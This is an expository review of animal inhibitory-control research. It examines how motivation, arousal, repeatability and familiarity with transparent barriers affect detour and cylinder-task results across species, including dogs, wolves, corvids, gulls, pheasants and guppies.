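Köhler saw something close to the predicted effect in a dog. The dog went around the fence when the food was some distance away, but when the food lay just behind the wire, it reportedly kept pushing at the wire instead. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* quotes Köhler's explanation that "the very nearness" of the target kept the dog from finding the solution.

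A dog that wants distant food enough to walk around a fence is unlikely to want it less at close range, and this dog had shown that it could make the detour. Köhler's observation is therefore good evidence that weak motivation did not cause this failure, although it was not a controlled experiment. Later studies support it. Kabadayi and colleagues report that human infants, long-tailed macaques and toads make detours more easily when the goal is farther away, as did the chicks separated from their cagemates.

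The usual explanation is that nearby food attracts the animal more strongly, which in the race model means a faster go process. Varying the distance leaves the barrier unchanged, so it avoids confusing the effect of a visible reward with that of a hard-to-see wall. But it also changes the route. Suppose a dog stands at the middle of a straight fence two metres long. If the food is 10 centimetres beyond the wire, walking to the end of the fence takes the dog from 0.1 metres away from the food to about 1 metre, ten times as far. If the food is 3 metres beyond the wire, the same walk takes it from 3 metres to about 3.2. A dog reluctant to move away from the food would find the second detour much easier, even if both pieces of food attracted it equally.

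How clearly the animal can see the reward also matters. Cats, chickens, dogs, infants and mice have done better with opaque barriers than with nearly identical clear ones, though Kabadayi and colleagues mention a study that may be an exception. Chickens also do better at a fence with horizontal bars than at one with vertical bars, probably because a moving bird sees the goal better between vertical bars. This comparison is useful because both fences are plainly solid objects. But herring gulls showed the reverse pattern, so visibility can't be the only way the bars affect performance.

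In these experiments, the reward stays the same and only its distance or visibility changes. How strongly the sight of food triggers a reach can change without any change in how much the animal values the food. For example, a dog may lunge at meat under its nose without wanting it more than when it was farther away.

### Hunger and body condition

If hunger makes animals go for food more quickly, well-fed animals should make fewer direct reaches. In an earlier study of toutouwai, small New Zealand robins, birds in better body condition did better on a cylinder task, which seemed to fit this prediction. McCallum and Shaw (2023), in *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)*, tested the idea again in the same species and found no such effect.

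McCallum and Shaw gave 45 wild robins a cylinder task and, the following year, gave 45 robins a U-shaped barrier to walk around. Thirty-one birds took both tests. After the birds had the usual practice with an opaque version, the experimenters counted how many trials each one needed with the clear version before it got six out of seven right. Body condition didn't predict the score, and neither did boldness, which they measured by how quickly a bird took a worm close to a person's feet. McCallum and Shaw also cite a study in which the body condition of pheasants made no difference to their detours.

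These results give little support to the hunger prediction, but they don't test it well. Body condition reflects a longer period, and a bird in good condition may still be hungry on a given morning. Better condition could also go with better health or more experience of finding food, either of which might help a bird detour without changing how strongly it wants to peck. A more direct test would be to feed the same birds different amounts before otherwise identical trials and count pecks at the wall. The number of trials a bird needs to reach six out of seven also depends on how fast it learns as well as how well it holds back.

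### Excitement in calm and excitable dogs

In *Increasing arousal enhances inhibitory control in calm but not excitable dogs*, Bray, MacLean and Hare (2015) changed the dogs' arousal during the test. They compared 30 pet dogs with 76 dogs in training to assist people with disabilities. Breeders and trainers select assistance dogs partly for calmness.

The researchers made a V-shaped barrier from clear shower curtains, with the open end facing away from the dog. An experimenter crouched inside with a treat. Before the test, a handler led each dog all the way around the barrier. In five trials, the experimenter called the dog in a low, flat voice. In five others, she called in a high, excited voice, waved the treat and made large arm movements. The researchers recorded whether the dog touched the curtain, whether it first went to the front or around the side, and how long it took to get the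 treat.

Extra excitement made the pet dogs worse at the task and the assistance dogs better. The researchers had expected this from the *Yerkes–Dodson law*, the idea that performance on a difficult task is best at moderate arousal. They counted tail wags as a rough measure of arousal. The pet dogs wagged faster before the test trials began, so extra excitement could have pushed them past the best level while bringing the assistance dogs closer to it.

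*Stress 'sweet spot' differs for mellow vs. hyper* (2015), a Duke University news release, describes a clear case of the harmful effect in one pet dog. According to Bray, the dog solved the first five trials quickly, then "choked" when the excited trials started. "She just couldn't figure it out," Bray said. The dog had just gone around the same barrier five times, so she could make the detour, and there is no obvious reason why a more enthusiastic invitation would make her want the treat less.

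The pet dogs' results fit the worked example, in which a stronger urge to go produces more direct approaches. The assistance dogs' results show the opposite. The race model can fit both results if arousal speeds up stopping in a calm dog and mainly speeds up going in an excited one, but the model alone does not predict this difference. The results are better evidence that the effect of arousal depends on how excited the animal already is than that the race model explains the effect.

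The excited trials changed more than arousal. Waving the treat made it easier to see, and eager calling gives a dog another reason to come. An excited dog may also run faster, which would shorten its time without any improvement in holding back. Touches and first approaches are therefore more useful than speed for judging inhibition.

The two groups of dogs differed in several ways besides calmness. The pets averaged about 62 months old and came from many breeds, while the assistance dogs averaged about 25 months old and were all Labradors or Labrador–golden retriever crosses. The assistance dogs had also received months of professional training. Any of these differences could have affected how the dogs responded to an excited person.

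The order of trials was balanced for the pets but not for the assistance dogs, 46 of which had the excited trials first. Practice should have helped most of the assistance dogs in the later, calm trials, so it can't explain why they did better when excited. Boredom or tiredness in the later trials might explain part of the difference.

### When an animal wants the food too little

Low motivation can cause a failed detour, so Dewulf and colleagues excluded birds that neither went around the barrier nor came near it. In McCallum and Shaw's study, a trial in which a robin neither pecked the wall nor took the worm within two minutes didn't count towards its score. The researchers normally stopped for the day after three such trials in a row.

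Bray and colleagues repeated any trial in which a dog didn't respond within 20 seconds. They excluded dogs that needed too many repeats or didn't eat food placed directly in front of them within 30 seconds. Ten of the 40 pet dogs didn't finish the test, for various reasons, compared with one of the 77 assistance dogs.

Counting ignored trials as failures can reverse which of two animals scores higher. Suppose two birds get ten trials each. A hungry bird goes around the wall seven times and pecks it three times. A well-fed bird goes around twice and ignores the apparatus in the other eight trials. If ignored trials count as failures, the hungry bird scores 70% and the well-fed bird 20%. If they are excluded, the hungry bird still scores 70%, but the well-fed bird scores 100%. We can't tell from either figure what the well-fed bird could do if it were hungry, because it succeeded only twice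 and may have done so when its urge to peck was weakest.

Low motivation can also produce an error that looks like poor inhibition. A direct reach takes very little effort, so an animal with a slight appetite might try it once, find the path blocked and decide the food isn't worth the time and effort of a detour. The jumping spiders that would stalk nearby prey at noon but rarely set out on a long detour may have been making a similar choice. An animal's behavior after its first mistake can help show how motivated it was. One that touches the barrier and leaves may not have wanted the food much, while Köhler's dog at the wire evidently did.

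Mixing easy trials in with the hard ones can help distinguish limited ability from weak motivation. *Does opportunistic testing bias cognitive performance in primates?* describes a test for monkeys in which the experimenter put food behind the middle of a clear panel in some trials and let half of it stick out past one edge in others. The experimenters included the second kind only as distractors, since a monkey could simply grab the food, but these trials can also be used to check throughout the session whether the monkey wants food. A monkey that takes the food at the edge and then bangs its hand on the panel in the next trial almost certainly still wants to eat.

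## The 36-species comparison and whether its tasks measure one ability

The cylinder task is cheap to run and suits almost any animal that can put its head or hand into a tube. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (2025) calls it a benchmark method because it allows direct comparisons between distantly related species. A species that usually goes to the open end ranks above one that usually hits the wall. But an individual animal can get the same score because it is hungry, slow to stop or late to notice the barrier, and any of these could also cause a difference in scores between two species.

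*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) reported the best-known comparison of this kind. Its 58 authors pooled results from 567 animals of 36 species, of which 29 were mammals (23 of them primates) and seven were birds. Thirty-two species took the cylinder task. Nine of the 36 couldn't take the A-not-B task, so 23 species have scores on both.

Before the cylinder test, an animal had to take food correctly from the opaque tube in four out of five consecutive trials. It then had ten trials with the clear tube. In the A-not-B task, it had only one trial, with three containers.

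Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53. Differences on one task therefore account for about 28% of the variation on the other. The correlation is a rough estimate because it comes from only 23 species. If we treat the species as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.77.

MacLean and colleagues then compared several explanations for the differences between species. Their analysis accounted for how closely the species were related, because close relatives such as chimpanzees and bonobos inherited many of the same traits from a recent common ancestor and so aren't independent pieces of evidence. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of performance. It explained considerably more of the variation than relative brain volume, which is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal's body mass. A gorilla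 has a much larger brain than a capuchin monkey, but much of that difference is expected from its larger body.

Among the primates, species that eat more kinds of food also scored higher. A varied diet might favour animals that can drop an unproductive way of getting food. This result is a correlation, though, so it can't show whether diet shaped inhibition, inhibition made a broader diet possible, or something else affected both. Social group size did not predict scores, although some researchers had expected it to because group life often requires an animal to hold back.

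MacLean and colleagues gave several reasons to trust the comparison. All the species took the same pretests. When a species was tested at more than one site, the results agreed, and earlier testing experience made no detectable difference. The researchers also used two tasks, so their conclusions didn't depend on the peculiarities of one apparatus.

An animal had to work for food to pass the pretests, so complete indifference to the food is unlikely to explain failure, though species may still have differed in how strongly the food attracted them. Agreement between sites shows that the scores aren't accidents of one laboratory, but a species with poor eyesight or a body unsuited to the tasks would do badly at every site. Using two tasks helps only if both require inhibitory control and share little else.

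### Ravens, jackdaws and guppies

Crows offer a good test of the brain-size result because they behave flexibly with small brains. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi and three co-authors gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, following the 2014 procedure. They set the results beside the earlier scores:

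| Species | Correct cylinder trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Coyote | 95.0% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1% | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
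| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

Jackdaws scored slightly above gorillas, whose brains are about 94 times as large. Ravens and chimpanzees both had perfect scores, so an animal doesn't need an ape-sized brain to pass this test. A harder test might still show a difference in inhibitory control between the two species.

Across ten bird species, three of them new, both absolute and relative brain volume still significantly predicted performance, and the model with absolute volume fitted better. This may be because brain volume is a fair guide to processing capacity among animals with similarly built brains but a poor one between distantly related groups. Bird brains, for example, can pack many neurons into a small space.

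Familiarity with clear surfaces could also explain part of the trend among birds. Zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange amazons from the 2014 comparison all improved significantly over their ten trials, so they were probably still learning about the apparatus. The ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows showed no such improvement and had been familiar with transparent objects since they were young.

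The crows made few errors, and in some of these the birds nudged the cylinder or seemed to be examining how it was attached, rather than trying to grab the food. These were scored as errors because the birds touched the front of the cylinder.

Guppies are a greater exception to the brain-size pattern. Their brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in the 2014 comparison. In *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*, Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and Bisazza (2017) trained ten guppies to enter an opaque cylinder for food, then gave each fish fifty trials with a clear one. The fish made the detour without touching the cylinder in 58% of trials. In their first ten trials they did so 53% of the time, compared with an average of 63% for the 32 species of mammals and birds, or 58% without the apes.

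*Inhibitory control in teleost fish* (2024), a review of the field, describes the guppies' performance as indistinguishable from that of most mammals and birds, which is true partly because the estimate is so imprecise. Over the first ten trials, the standard deviation between fish was about 30 percentage points, which with ten fish gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 74% for the mean. Guppies could be well below the average mammal or somewhat above it. Either way, they did far better than a steep relationship with brain size would predict.

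A cold-blooded fish needs less food than a mammal of the same size, so guppies might have held back easily because they weren't very hungry. Lucon-Xiccato and colleagues tested this by giving twelve other guppies a clear C-shaped barrier with a group of guppies behind it instead of food. Correct trials rose from fewer than 20% at first to 49% over the last two of five days. The researchers took this as evidence that the first group's success wasn't due to a lack of interest in food. The evidence is moderate, because the barrier was larger than the cylinder and had a different shape, and the fish had no practice with an opaque version. The scoring also differed, since a fish failed the barrier trial if it swam into the space between the wings, even if it never touched the plastic.

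### Agreement between species and between individuals

If two tasks measure the same ability, individuals that do well on one should usually do well on the other. A correlation between species averages doesn't guarantee this. Here are invented scores, in percent, for four animals from each of three species:

| Species and task | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 | Animal 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
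| A, first task | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| A, second task | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B, first task | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| B, second task | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| C, first task | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| C, second task | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 |

The species averages on the two tasks agree perfectly, but within each species, an animal's score on the first task doesn't predict its score on the second. Suppose the experimenters' food excites species A much more than species C. Animals of species A would then lunge at it in both tasks, and the averages would agree even if both species were equally able to stop themselves. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Comparative psychometrics*, using motivation as their example.

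Völter and colleagues also used existing data to test whether individuals' results on one task correlated with their results on another. Two of the paper's four authors, Josep Call and Amanda Seed, had also co-authored the 2014 comparison. According to Loyant and colleagues, the reanalysis found no correlation between the cylinder and A-not-B tasks among the individuals in that comparison. In a separate dataset covering three primate species and four inhibition tasks, the A-not-B task correlated with a variant of the cylinder task in two species, and no other correlation was significant. Völter and colleagues concluded that no clear pattern supported a common ability behind the individual differences.

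The missing correlation doesn't rule out species differences in inhibitory control. Nearly all great apes pass the cylinder task, so there is hardly any variation among them to correlate with anything else. They could still differ greatly in inhibitory control from a species whose members nearly all fail. But the missing correlation does remove one good reason for reading the scores as measures of inhibitory control, because the agreement between species averages could come from differences in motivation, vision or body shape.

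Völter and colleagues recommend looking closely at mistakes. A researcher can't tell whether an animal has suppressed a direct reach if no animal of its kind ever makes one. In a three-container A-not-B task, Völter's team would count searches at A separately from searches at the container that never held food.

### Dogs and wolves

Dogs are easier to recruit in large numbers than most animals, and several teams have given the same dogs more than one test. In *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) gave 67 dogs a battery of common tests and had their owners complete a questionnaire about the dogs' impulsivity. The dogs' results did not correlate across the tests. Loyant and colleagues list three other dog studies that found no significant correlation between tasks such as the cylinder, the barrier and the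 A-not-B.

The lack of agreement between tasks matters when researchers compare dogs with wolves. In *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control* (2015), dogs living in packs made significantly fewer mistakes than wolves on the cylinder task. The wolves tended to touch the clear wall beside the food with a nose or paw before moving to the opening. Practice with the opaque tube didn't explain the dogs' success, since pet dogs tested on the clear tube without that practice also did well. But Loyant and colleagues report that performance on the cylinder task didn't correlate with performance on a barrier task in the same animals. The result is therefore better evidence about how dogs and wolves handle clear tubes than about how domestication affected inhibition in general.

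The later paper *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities in a non-social test battery* (2018) bases its conclusion on a wider set of tests, none of which involved people. It also questions the older evidence that wolves lack inhibition, which is that they struggle more than dogs when handlers hold them back from food. A wolf may struggle because it has trouble stopping itself or because it gets frustrated more easily when it can't reach something it wants.

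The best evidence that inhibitory-control tasks measure one ability comes from a study of 552 dogs. Loyant and colleagues report that when Evan MacLean and others gave these dogs a large battery of cognitive tasks, the cylinder task and two barrier tasks loaded on the same factor. This means that dogs that did well on one of these three tasks tended to do well on the others.

Part of the disagreement could come from sample size. A correlation of about 0.08 is enough to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with 552 dogs, but with 67 dogs it has to reach 0.24. A weak link between tasks could therefore show up clearly in the large sample and usually be missed in the smaller ones. If the link is that weak, a dog's cylinder score is still a poor predictor of how it will do at a barrier.

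The cylinder and barrier tasks both involve getting around a wall to food, and a shared factor could reflect a dog's eagerness, experience of clear surfaces or skill at learning the movement, any of which could affect all three scores. The finding supports a common element in detour tasks, but it gives much less support to combining the cylinder task with the A-not-B task, in which nothing blocks the way.

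### Gulls in three tasks

Measuring both how quickly an animal approaches the food and how well it stops can help show which of the two carries over from one task to another. Part 2 of *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals*, published in January 2026, measured both in 120 young herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls. The researchers raised the birds from eggs and gave them experience of opaque and transparent barriers before testing. Each bird had one trial on each of three tasks, always in the same order.

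In the barrier task, the gull had to get around a clear panel to reach a bowl of fish. The next day, in what the researchers call a thwarting task, it was given a bowl of fish under a clear lid it could not remove, with one free piece on top. Since the gull has no way to reach the fish under the lid, the sensible response is to stop pecking.

The *stop-change task*, given about a week later, was the most similar to the stop-signal test. The gull saw fish on its right and ran towards it. Halfway there, it broke an infrared beam, which released a seesaw that covered that fish and uncovered fish on the left. The gull then had to stop and turn.

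The researchers scored "going" as the time each bird took to reach the apparatus, or to break the beam in the stop-change task. Their measures of "stopping" were the time to get around the panel, the time spent pecking at the panel or the lid, the time to change direction after the seesaw moved, and how close the bird came to the old food location. Eighty-seven gulls took part in all three tasks.

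They reported each correlation with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is a correlation with how probable they are if there isn't. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is a correlation, and a factor of 0.25 means they are four times as probable if there isn't.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Going: barrier and thwarting | 0.30 | 10.7 |
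| Going: barrier and stop-change | 0.39 | 196 |
| Going: thwarting and stop-change | 0.44 | 943 |
| Pecking at panel and pecking at lid | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Time to get around panel and pecking at lid | −0.15 | 0.59 |
| Time to get around panel and time to turn | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Time to get around panel and closest distance to old food | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Pecking at panel and time to turn | −0.01 | 0.25 |
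| Pecking at panel and closest distance to old food | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| Pecking at lid and time to turn | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| Pecking at lid and closest distance to old food | −0.25 | 3.1 |

Gulls that went quickly to the food in one task tended to do so in the others, but the measures of stopping mostly did not correlate with each other. Most surprisingly, the time a gull spent pecking at a clear panel did not predict the time it spent pecking at a clear lid. These two measures looked the most alike, and the researchers had expected them to correlate because both tasks required the bird to stop repeating an action that brought no food.

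Only two stopping measures were clearly linked across tasks: time spent pecking at the lid and closest distance to the old food. The relationship was negative because birds that pecked longer came closer to the old food, so poor stopping in one task went with poor stopping in the other. But a bird that runs faster will get closer before it can turn, even if it stops just as quickly. The researchers thought the link might come from going rather than stopping, or from a tendency to explore. They also mention unpublished results in which gulls that pecked longer at a lid ate more when food was available.

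In the race model's terms, the gulls' go process carried over between tasks. How willingly or quickly an animal approaches food could therefore affect its ranking on several "inhibition" tests and make them appear to agree. The researchers can't say exactly what the going measures reflect, but hunger, fear, walking speed and decision speed are all candidates. Reluctance to take part is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlations changed little when the analysis included only the 52 birds that had entered the test area without a push in all three tasks.

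The experiment gives weaker evidence about stopping than about going. Each gull had only one trial per task, so nobody knows whether one that pecked for thirty seconds would have done the same the next morning. Seventeen birds in the stop-change task never turned, and the researchers scored them at the longest possible time. The two measures of stopping within that task seemed unrelated when these birds were included, but correlated strongly when they were left out.

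### Repeatability and noisy scores

*Repeatability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

R = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

V(between) is the variance between individuals' long-run averages, and V(within) is the variance in one individual's scores across tests. If R is 1, every animal gets its usual score each time, but if R is close to 0, an animal's score on one day is almost no help in predicting its score on another.

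Random variation weakens the correlation between tasks. If two tasks have repeatabilities R₁ and R₂, the correlation researchers can expect to see is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

The 2014 comparison gave each animal ten cylinder trials and one A-not-B trial. If each animal had a fixed chance of passing any trial, the same in both tasks, one ability would determine both scores. If these chances averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the repeatability of an animal's result would be 0.2² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.16 for one trial and about 0.66 for the average of ten. The expected correlation between the two tasks' scores would then be √(0.16 × 0.66), or about 0.32, even though the true correlation is 1.

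Researchers would need about 74 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.32, but the comparison averaged about 16 per species. Species averages are less noisy because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. If species' pass rates varied by the same 20 points, an average over 16 animals with one trial each would have a repeatability of about 0.75. Scores on the tasks could therefore correlate across species but seem unrelated across individuals, even if the tasks measured exactly the same thing.

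This makes the lack of individual correlations in the 2014 data much weaker evidence against a single ability than it first appears. It still doesn't show that the tasks measure one ability, since two unrelated tasks would also show no correlation. Loyant and colleagues similarly warn that it may be premature to conclude that inhibitory control consists of several separate abilities before researchers know how repeatable the tasks are.

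The expected correlation between two noisy measures can't exceed √(R₁ × R₂), so the gulls' correlations of 0.30 to 0.44 suggest that the going measures were at least moderately repeatable. There is no similar evidence for the stopping measures. The correlation of 0.79 between a gull's time to get around the panel and its time spent pecking at it doesn't show repeatability, because both times come from the same trial and every second of pecking delays the detour.

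Studies that retested animals after a long gap had mixed results. McCallum and Shaw gave toutouwai the cylinder task and then the U-shaped barrier, and found moderate repeatability across a year. An earlier study of the same species found no significant long-term repeatability in detour scores. McCallum and Shaw also cite evidence that detour scores had low but significant repeatability in great tits, and that in Australian magpies they were highly repeatable over a short period but not over a long one.

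McCallum and Shaw also compared the toutouwai's detour scores with their scores on a reversal task. Each bird learned which of two covered wells held a mealworm, and then the experimenters moved the reward to the other well. This is similar to the A-not-B task, but the birds had up to 120 trials to change their choice, so the scores contain much more information than a single search. Detour and reversal scores were unrelated. Both were moderately repeatable, so noise is a less convincing explanation for the missing correlation than it was in the 2014 data. This is fairly good evidence that, at least in this species, holding back from visible food and giving up a learned location depend on different things.

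High repeatability wouldn't show what a task measures, because a bird that is always greedy or always timid may score about the same every year. McCallum and Shaw also found no evidence that the differences between birds were inherited, which suggests upbringing or experience may account for many of them. Repeating a detour test reduces random error but also gives the animals practice.

### Pooled scores and larger samples

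Loyant and colleagues averaged published scores by animal group, using studies from 2000 to June 2023. On the cylinder task, great apes scored close to perfect. Carnivores other than dogs averaged 79.8%, dogs 72.9%, mammals other than primates and carnivores 66.1%, and corvids and parrots 65.6%. Fish averaged 48.5% on barrier tasks.

Scores varied widely within the groups behind these averages. Ravens scored 100%, far above the average for corvids and parrots combined. Guppies recently descended from wild fish seem to have done better at a barrier task than domesticated ones, so even a single species may not have one typical score. Samples were also often small, with a median of 12 animals across all groups and only 7 both for great apes and for corvids and parrots.

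The same group can also do well on one task and poorly on another. Great apes scored near-perfectly on the cylinder task but averaged 24.2% on the swing-door task, where pushing the door nearer the food knocks the food out of reach. Choosing between the two doors at random would give 50%, so the apes were evidently drawn to the wrong one. None of the three monkey species tested succeeded. The apes' cylinder scores therefore can't mean that they can hold back from food whenever doing so would help. The cylinder may be too easy for apes, or the swing door may require them to understand how the doors work.

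The A-not-B scores raise a similar problem, because a low average can combine animals that couldn't abandon a habit with animals that never followed the food's movement. Mammals outside the primates and carnivores averaged 24.9%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among three containers. Asian elephants scored zero, possibly because of their eyesight. No corvid or parrot passed, although New Caledonian crows did much better after practice at following a person's hand.

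Loyant and colleagues recommend that researchers name the response an animal has to suppress, check that animals make the expected kind of mistake, and retest the same individuals later. Researchers should then use several tasks that differ as much as possible except in requiring inhibition. Otherwise, scores could correlate across tasks because of differences in attention or appetite rather than inhibitory control.

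Larger collaborations can at least improve the samples. In *ManyFishes*, Prétôt, Agrillo and colleagues (2025) describe an international project that has given the cylinder task to 444 fish of 22 species. By December 2025, the team had finished collecting data and was starting the analysis. It plans to examine the effects of species, natural history, age, sex, trial number and testing site, and to compare the fish with mammals and birds.

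Every fish had two days to explore the cylinder and then a series of trials in which it had to swim in and out, to reduce differences in experience. This should make comparisons among the fish fairer, but comparisons with the 2014 animals harder, since those animals didn't get the same preparation. The team chose species largely because it could obtain and test them. About 20 fish per species is enough for a useful average and for a first look at whether brain size predicts performance among fish. The project used only the cylinder task, so it didn't test whether a fish that avoids the clear wall would also abandon an old feeding place or stop pecking at food it can't reach.

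## Experience with transparent barriers

Animals rarely encounter solid, transparent objects outside human buildings. When a worm is nearby and seems unobstructed, an animal can nearly always walk up and take it. So a young bird that pecks at a worm inside a clear tube is behaving sensibly, since it has no reason to hold back before its beak hits the plastic. Practice with an opaque tube doesn't teach the bird that something it can see through may be solid, so even a bird with excellent self-restraint could fail its first trial with a clear tube.

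### Pheasants that had never met clear plastic

Researchers often don't know how much glass or clear plastic an animal had encountered before a test. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) controlled for this in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* by hatching 200 pheasants in incubators and raising them in four matching pens without transparent barriers. They analysed data from the 81 birds that took part in every trial.

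Each bird took both a cylinder task and a barrier task. Some birds started with the cylinder and others with the barrier, to balance the order. In each task, a bird had four trials with an opaque apparatus and then, the next day, three trials with a clear one. In every trial, one mealworm lay free in front of the apparatus and another lay inside or behind it. The researchers timed how quickly the bird took each worm and counted its pecks at the apparatus.

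The birds pecked far more at the clear versions than at the opaque ones and took longer to get the worm from them. They took the free worm about as quickly in front of a clear apparatus as in front of an opaque one, so fear of a new object is an unlikely explanation. They pecked less over the three trials.

Experience with one task also helped with the other. On their first clear trial, birds that had done the other task pecked less and reached the worm sooner than birds new to clear plastic. The cylinder and the barrier have different shapes, so van Horik and colleagues concluded that the birds had learned something general about transparent obstacles. The experienced birds were slightly older, but only three days separated the two sets of tests.

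The experienced birds had also practiced going around things more, including four extra trials with an opaque apparatus. They took the free worm faster too, so they may have been more at ease in the test chamber. That could explain their speed, but it less obviously explains why they pecked less. A group given the same amount of practice with only opaque objects would show how much of the benefit came from learning about transparency.

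Birds' pecks in one task were only weakly correlated with their pecks in the other. The correlation was 0.122, and with 81 birds the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.33. The time taken to reach the worm was more consistent, with a repeatability of 0.26. The low correlation for pecks suggests that either task may be unreliable for ranking individual birds. It doesn't prove that the tasks require different abilities, because it is based on single trials, and the second trial came after experience that had already changed the birds' behaviour.

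### Appetite and persistence

The free worm was also a check on appetite. How quickly a bird took it was unrelated to how well the bird did on the tasks, and neither sex nor body condition made a difference. Van Horik and colleagues therefore thought differences in food motivation were unlikely to explain their results. But birds that took the worm quickly in one task were no quicker than others in the second (repeatability was zero), which the researchers attributed to how little the times varied. If nearly every bird takes the worm at once, we can tell that they all wanted food, but not which birds wanted it most.

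A separate test measured persistence by giving each bird one minute with a sealed clear dish of about 70 mealworms, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. The average number of pecks fell from 50 in the morning to 14 in the afternoon, but birds that pecked more in the first trial also tended to peck more in the second. The more persistent birds also pecked more at the first clear cylinder or barrier they met, but they didn't take longer to get the worm.

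Van Horik and colleagues treat persistence as a motivational trait that confounds the detour score. The gull experiment in *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* used a very similar test, with fish under a clear lid, to measure how well a bird can stop itself. Pecking at sealed food could reflect eagerness, poor inhibitory control or slow learning about clear plastic. The large drop within one day suggests that learning contributed considerably to the pheasants' scores.

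The gulls didn't show the same link between pecking at sealed food and pecking at a barrier. *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* points out that the gulls already had experience of clear objects. So did the red junglefowl in another study that found no link, whereas the pheasants had no such experience. If the link appears only in inexperienced birds, differences in how fast they learn about transparency would be a natural explanation. The gulls, unlike the pheasants, also had a free piece of fish on top of the lid, which may have encouraged them to keep pecking.

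Pheasants that sampled more kinds of food in a two-minute test also pecked more at the barriers, whereas in the 2014 comparison, primate species with broader diets scored higher. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the pheasant test compared individuals of one species, and eager birds might both try more foods and peck harder at a visible worm.

### A learned turn that looks like restraint

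An animal that goes around the same barrier many times may learn a fixed movement, such as "go left". Psychologists call this response learning. In *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019) tested whether response learning could improve a bird's score on the cylinder task.

The analysis covered the 62 of 126 pheasant chicks that got the worm in every trial. The chicks first had five trials with an opaque cylinder and then two with a clear one. They averaged 0.6 pecks on the last opaque trial and 31 on the first clear trial, and only two chicks went to an open end without pecking the wall. On the second clear trial they pecked about 26% less.

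One peck is enough to feel that plastic is solid, so the researchers think most of the later pecks had some cause other than ignorance. They concede that it is hard to rule out that the birds were exploring an unfamiliar material. A chick may need many pecks to learn that a surface won't give way.

Next, each bird had ten trials in which it had to go around a clear panel to reach mealworms, with only one side open. The panel always stood on the same side of the chamber for one group and alternated between left and right for the other. The researchers then removed the panel from its frame for one trial, to see whether the birds would still go around, and finally retested them with the clear cylinder.

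| | Stationary panel | Moving panel |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 37 | 25 |
| Walked straight through the empty frame | 70% | 92% |
| Pecks at the clear cylinder after training, compared with before | About 58% fewer | About 4% more |

Both groups had the same number of trials with the clear panel, and so a similar chance to learn about transparency. Van Horik and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the fixed movement that the first group could learn. A bird that moves to the side as soon as it sees the apparatus would peck less even if its ability to stop itself were unchanged.

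The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Most birds in both groups walked straight through the empty frame, which a bird following a fixed routine wouldn't do. But they had walked through the same frame four times before the researchers fitted the panel, so they knew that route too. Birds that took the shortcut improved as much on the cylinder as birds that went around the frame.

The group with the moving panel also pecked more on the first training trial, before the panel had moved, so the two groups may have differed by chance. The study had no untrained group, so we don't know how much the birds would have improved without the panel. The researchers suggest checking whether birds enter the cylinder on the side they practised, which would be a more direct sign of a learned movement.

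The moving group's result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the 2018 experiment, that knowledge of clear plastic carries over from one apparatus to another. If it does carry over, ten more trials with a clear panel should have reduced those birds' pecks at the cylinder, but they didn't. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiment may have come from practising a movement. Alternatively, the changing position of the panel may have unsettled the birds and hidden what they had learned about transparency.

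### Making the barrier visible

If birds fail because they don't notice the barrier, marking it might help. Dewulf and colleagues tested whether birds do better when the markings look like something their species can't push through. Chickens and quails come from ground-living ancestors that pushed through tall grass, so vertical bars might look passable to them. Young gulls in sand dunes may treat upright stems as impenetrable, so they should recognise vertical bars as an obstacle more easily. The researchers expected no difference in canaries.

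In earlier experiments, bar direction had opposite effects on chickens and gulls, which seemed to support this. Quails had also made more wrong choices with vertical bars. But the gull result came from only five birds.

Dewulf and colleagues tested 60 birds of each species (58 for quails), with three trials at each type of barrier. They fixed their predictions and had them reviewed before collecting any data. They found no sign that the better type of bar depended on the species, either in the time birds took to get around the barrier or in the time they spent in front of it. Overall, the birds avoided the strip in front of the barrier in 38% of trials with horizontal bars and 30% with vertical bars, which suggests a small advantage for horizontal bars, but not one related to the species' natural surroundings.

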